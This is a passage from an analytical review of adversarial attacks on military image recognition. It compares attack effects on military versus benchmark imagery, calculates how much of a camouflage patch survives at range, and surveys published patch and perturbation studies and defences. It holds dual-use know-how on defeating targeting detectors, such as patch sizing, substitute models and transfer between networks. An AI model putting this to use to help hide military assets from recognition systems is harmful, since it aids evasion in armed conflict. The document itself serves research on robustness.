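Most research on adversarial examples uses public collections of everyday photographs, such as ImageNet and CIFAR10. An army could judge its own risk from those results if attacks affected military images in the same way. The closest available comparison is between two earlier experiments that used the same attack against the same detector, YOLOv3, at nearly the same epsilon. On everyday photographs, Chow and colleagues' universal perturbation cut the detector's mAP by 83 per cent. In TNO's videos of military vehicles, the mean cut was 75 to 97 per cent, depending on the type of video, for vehicles the attacker had no footage of.

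The result on public benchmark images was therefore a fair guide to the result on military images. But the two kinds of image differ in several ways, and some of the effects of these differences may have cancelled out.

| | Everyday benchmark photographs | Military imagery | Who should gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Usually large and central | Often a few dozen pixels long | The defender, against patches |
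| Viewpoint | Mostly eye level | From above, or from kilometres away | The attacker, if the viewpoint is predictable |
| Signal | Colour | Colour, grey, heat or radar echoes | The defender |
| Classes | Mostly dissimilar, such as ships and frogs | Often similar, such as two types of tank | An attacker who wants a wrong label |
| Training images per class | About 1,300 in ImageNet, 5,000 in CIFAR10 | Often a few hundred or fewer | The attacker |
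| Accuracy without an attack | Usually high | Near-perfect on clear pictures, poor at long range | Unclear |

### How much of a patch reaches the detector

Suppose a camera records 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and has a field of view 2 degrees wide. Its focal length in pixels is

$$f = \frac{960}{\tan 1^\circ} \approx 55{,}000 .$$

A camera films a 7-metre-long tank from the side. The tank carries a square patch whose sides are a fifth of the tank's length. The software shrinks each frame to a width of 640 pixels before detection.

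| | At 2 km | At 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the tank as recorded | 192 pixels | 38 pixels |
| Length of the tank after shrinking | 64 pixels | 13 pixels |
| Patch as recorded | 38 by 38 pixels | 8 by 8 pixels |
| Patch after shrinking | 13 by 13 pixels | Less than 3 by 3 pixels |

A pattern computed as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares has 4,096 squares. It covers about 165 pixels of the detector's input at 2 kilometres and about 7 at 10 kilometres. At the longer range, each pixel averages some 600 squares, leaving little more than a few blotches of mixed colour. In an everyday photograph, an object might be 150 pixels wide when it reaches the network. A square patch a fifth as wide as the object would cover 900 pixels, more than five times as many as on the tank at 2 kilometres.

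A defender could cut the frame into tiles instead of shrinking it. The detector would then receive nine times as many pixels of both the tank and the patch.

Distance doesn't blur a perturbation added to the video feed. Greater distance didn't clearly make this kind of attack more effective either, since the drops in mean average precision (mAP) that TNO reported didn't grow steadily with range.

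### Grey images

Yuk and Cho's review describes a South Korean team that collected 3,433 pictures of warships and converted them to greyscale, because the electro-optical trackers on ships work in greyscale. The conversion removes part of the pattern in a colourful adversarial patch, since red and green areas of equal brightness become the same grey.

Grey imagery may also weaken a digital attack, because each pixel has one value instead of three. If the weights are of similar size, the rule for linear classifiers given earlier implies that the attacker can move the score only a third as far. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on military images by training the same network on colour and grey versions and attacking both.

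### Satellite scenes that change between visits

Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) describe *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* as the first study, as far as they know, of adversarial examples for satellite imagery in visible light. They argue that an attacker on the ground often knows a good deal about the sensor's viewpoint and how materials will look from above. But the satellite returns only every few days, and by then the scene may have changed, for example from a green field to a bare one, while the pattern on the ground stays the same.

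The researchers used Functional Map of the World, a public set of over a million satellite images, in which a classifier assigns each scene to one of 63 types of land use or building. They selected 66 places with at least eight usable images each. For each place, they computed a square, opaque patch meant to make the classifier label the scene as a crop field, a hospital, an office building or a park. The software scaled the patch to the same size in metres in every image. These are the shares of images that the classifier got wrong:

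| Width of patch | Computed on one image: intended label | Computed on one image: any wrong label | Computed on four images: intended label | Computed on four images: any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 38.1% | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 15.5% | 43.2% | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 67.3% |

The columns for any wrong label are weak evidence that the patch's pattern causes the errors. A patch 50 metres wide in the middle of the scene may cause them just by covering the building that the classifier needs to see, and the paper reports no test with a plain patch. The columns for the intended label are better evidence, because covering the building would rarely produce one particular label out of 62 wrong ones.

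Even those figures may overstate how well a patch works on new images. The researchers measured success across whole sequences, apparently including the images on which they had computed the patch. In a sequence of eight, success on one image gives a rate of 12.5 per cent and success on four gives 50 per cent, so the images used to compute the patch could account for most of the reported rates. In one example, a patch made the classifier mislabel the first image of a helipad, but the classifier correctly recognised the second, which looked very similar.

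Czaja and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the patch covered more pixels. Attacks often failed on large scenes such as stadiums and shopping malls, where the same patch takes up fewer pixels once the software has shrunk the image. This agrees with the tank example, although stadiums may also be easier to recognise for other reasons.

The experiment was entirely digital, and the researchers left out cloudy images, low sun and steep viewing angles. The patches are also far too large for a vehicle, so the results are more relevant to hiding what a building or an airfield is for than to hiding a tank.

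### Forty-three models tested on aerial images

In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) tested 23 classifiers on AID, a set of 10,000 Google Earth images of 30 kinds of place, and 20 detectors trained on DOTA. AutoAttack, one of their five digital attacks on the classifiers, reduced the accuracy of every one to below 0.05 per cent when it had full access to the model.

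An ordinary CIFAR10 classifier does just as badly, with 0.0 per cent accuracy under the same attack. These results show that aerial images give an undefended network no protection against a strong white-box attack. They don't show which kind of image is easier to attack, since both accuracies are practically zero.

The fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack, left most of the aerial classifiers more than 50 per cent accurate with the smallest perturbations, and it had little effect when the researchers computed those perturbations on a different network. With larger perturbations, most accuracies fell below 30 per cent in the white-box tests. Perturbations transferred poorly between transformers and convolutional networks, but well between versions of the same design. For example, those computed on the 50-layer ResNet also worked on ResNets with 18 to 152 layers.

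The Norwegian warship patterns often failed to transfer, even between ResNets of different depths. Mei and colleagues' results may differ because of the attack rather than the subject of the images, since they perturbed the whole image and the Norwegian team changed only parts of the ship.

The researchers also tested printed patches on 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400, which adds measurements to the physical demonstrations by Lian's group. AP-PA patches computed on other detectors reduced YOLOv2's average confidence from 0.86 to 0.32 or less, but reduced that of the largest YOLOv5 only from 0.91 to between 0.78 and 0.90. As in the digital tests, the older detector was much more vulnerable.

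Patterns in the background worked much better. A pattern computed on the smallest YOLOv5 lowered the confidence of 18 of the 19 other detectors to 0.21 or less. The exception, YOLOv5m, stayed at 0.39, although the paper's text gives values below 0.208 for all of them. Another background pattern, computed on YOLOv2, left the largest YOLOv5 with a confidence of 0.89, so whether the attack works can depend on the choice of substitute model.

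The background results are hard to apply to a real airfield because of the scale. At 1:400, a printed sheet one metre wide represents a surface 400 metres wide. The scale models also can't reproduce the haze between a satellite and the ground.

### What the robustness records mean for an army

Public benchmarks also show how well a defended classifier can do. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods. In April 2026, the model with the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 scored 73.71 per cent at an epsilon of 8/255, and 93.68 per cent without an attack. The model dates from 2024, and its designers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. Another 2024 model, based on a method called MeanSparse, at first scored 75.28 per cent under attack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10 per cent.

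On ImageNet, where the usual epsilon is 4/255, the leaderboard's best accuracy under attack was about 59.6 per cent in June 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) explores adversarial training with larger models and more data, so higher accuracy is probably possible.

These records concern faint changes to the whole image, so they are relevant to an altered video feed but not to a patch or a coat of paint. TNO also used an epsilon of 8 out of 255 for the video feed, but it attacked a detector, whereas these records concern classifiers.

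Models defended against adversarial examples usually make more errors on ordinary images than undefended ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. The 30 defended ImageNet models averaged 73.12 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 46.69 per cent under attack. Undefended networks of the same designs were 8.52 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images.

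Suppose an undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, and all errors matter equally. If $a$ is the share of images that an enemy has altered, the two kinds of network make equally many errors when

$$8.52\,(1-a) = 46.69\,a, \qquad a \approx 0.15 .$$

The average defended network is then the better choice only if the enemy has altered more than 15 per cent of the images. An army may choose it at a lower percentage, because an altered image is more likely to show something important. It could also keep the ordinary network and add other defences, such as signed images.

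### Similar tanks and few pictures of them

The RobustBench leaderboard also includes results for one 2023 training method on two datasets with different numbers of classes. CIFAR10 has 10 classes with 5,000 training images each, while CIFAR100 has 100 classes with 500 each, and the images in both are equally small. With the same network design and 50 million synthetic images, the method's accuracy under attack was 70.69 per cent on CIFAR10 and 42.66 per cent on CIFAR100.

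Part of the gap exists without an attack, since accuracy on unaltered images is also lower on CIFAR100 (75.22 per cent) than on CIFAR10 (93.25 per cent). But the attack also turned a larger share of correct answers into wrong ones, 43 per cent on CIFAR100 compared with 24 per cent on CIFAR10. CIFAR100 has both more classes and fewer pictures of each, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

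Military recognition often involves few training images per class and classes that look alike. *A Study on the Construction of a Tank Dataset for Fine-grained Classification* (Im, Lee and Kim, 2025) describes a collection of over 4,400 images of 34 tank models used by countries around the Korean Peninsula, or about 130 images per model. The researchers, from the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems, want software to recognise a T-55 as a T-55 and not just as an armoured vehicle. Such tanks differ in details that may cover only a few pixels, so a small change to the image could well be enough to change the label.

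This helps an attacker who is satisfied with any wrong label, even that of another tank.

The shortage of pictures helps the attacker in another way. Im and colleagues took a public network, Inception-v4, and trained it further on their tank images. An attacker who guesses this can build a substitute model from the same network. The defender also has too few photographs to directly copy the training method behind the CIFAR10 record, and would have to generate most of the training images.

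Without an attack, a detector's accuracy depends more on the kind of picture than on whether it shows military objects. Yuk and Cho report mAPs of 0.98 to nearly 1 for tanks from four countries, 0.95 to nearly 1 for warships and up to 0.97 for F-16s. The tank and warship pictures came from the internet, and the F-16 pictures came from film of the aircraft. TNO's detector, however, did badly at long range even without an attack. A near-perfect score on internet pictures is therefore a poor guide to a detector's accuracy on surveillance imagery.

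### Which military images are open

Researchers without access to military archives can use a few other collections. MSTAR contains radar images, the US Army's target-recognition database contains visible and infrared video, and sets such as RarePlanes contain satellite images with labelled military aircraft. Yuk and Cho mention the Military Tank Dataset on the data-sharing website Kaggle, which one South Korean team combined with internet pictures of Russian and Chinese tanks that resemble North Korea's. The abstract of the Hanwha study doesn't state whether other researchers can obtain its tank images.

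Im and colleagues say good training data is hard to get because of security, scarcity and a lack of variety. Yuk and Cho write that the remaining sources of images of an enemy's weapons include propaganda films, military parades and air shows. Tanks at a parade are clean, close to the camera and in full view, while tanks in the field may be behind trees, under camouflage or in dust. Yuk and Cho argue that training images need to include such obstacles.

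Armed forces have good reasons to keep reconnaissance images secret. Releasing them would reveal how much detail a sensor can record and which vehicles an army can recognise, and would give attackers data to train a better substitute model. However, the secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether published attacks work on these images.

### Are studies of military targets really missing?

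Lee and colleagues, who attacked the helicopter classifier, saw a significant absence of studies on real military data and models. Yet at least ten publications before theirs, which appeared in March 2024, attacked recognition of military objects or computed patterns to hide them:

| Target | Publications found | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Warships | Three from Norway, 2019–2020 | Ship enthusiasts' photographs |
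| Aircraft | One from the Netherlands (2020), one from Australia (2022) | Public satellite images and photographs |
| Vehicles in radar images | Three, 2021–2022 | Radar images, mainly MSTAR |
| A Humvee | One from RAND, 2022 | RAND's own drone pictures |
| Tanks | One from South Korea, 2023 | Pictures of tanks |

The claim that these studies don't use real military data is too strong if "real military data" means pictures of real military objects. It is nearly right if the phrase means images from sensors that armed forces operate or pay for, because only the radar studies clearly used such images, though the South Korean Agency for Defense Development's 2021 study of infrared detectors may have too. The equivalent claim about models is the strongest, since none of the ten publications reports an attack on recognition software in military service.

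The count is a minimum because some studies are secret and surveys can miss others. Mei and colleagues list 15 papers on attacks against aerial detectors up to 2023, including the Dutch study of aircraft but not the Australian one or RAND's, so a researcher who relied on their survey could underestimate how many military studies exist. The listed papers also leave a gap in testing, since 11 of the 15 tested only white-box attacks and 8 were purely digital.

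Several more studies have appeared since March 2024, including SAIPAS on radar and *AI-Driven Adaptive Camouflage Pattern Generation for Helicopter Detection Evasion*. Others are hard to classify as military or civilian. Quaranta (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, attacks software that detects drones, which may be military or recreational. The abstract of *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026) gives drone inspection and aerial logistics as the applications, although the title sounds military.

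### Comparisons that nobody has published

None of these studies isolates the effect of a military subject. To do that, a researcher could film military and civilian trucks of similar size with one camera, at the same ranges and on the same ground, then train one detector on both and attack both with the same epsilon. If the attack success rates matched, results for civilian vehicles would be a much better guide to military ones than they are now.

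The effect of similar classes would be even easier to test. With the Korean tank pictures, a researcher could train one classifier to distinguish all 34 models and another to distinguish a few broad families, then run the same attack on both. Adding adversarial training to each would show how much ordinary accuracy a defended tank classifier loses. In Bunzel's study, adversarially trained networks lost an average of 14 percentage points on CIFAR100 and 8 on CIFAR10, compared with undefended networks of the same design. No published figure shows whether the loss would be larger or smaller for 34 similar tanks.
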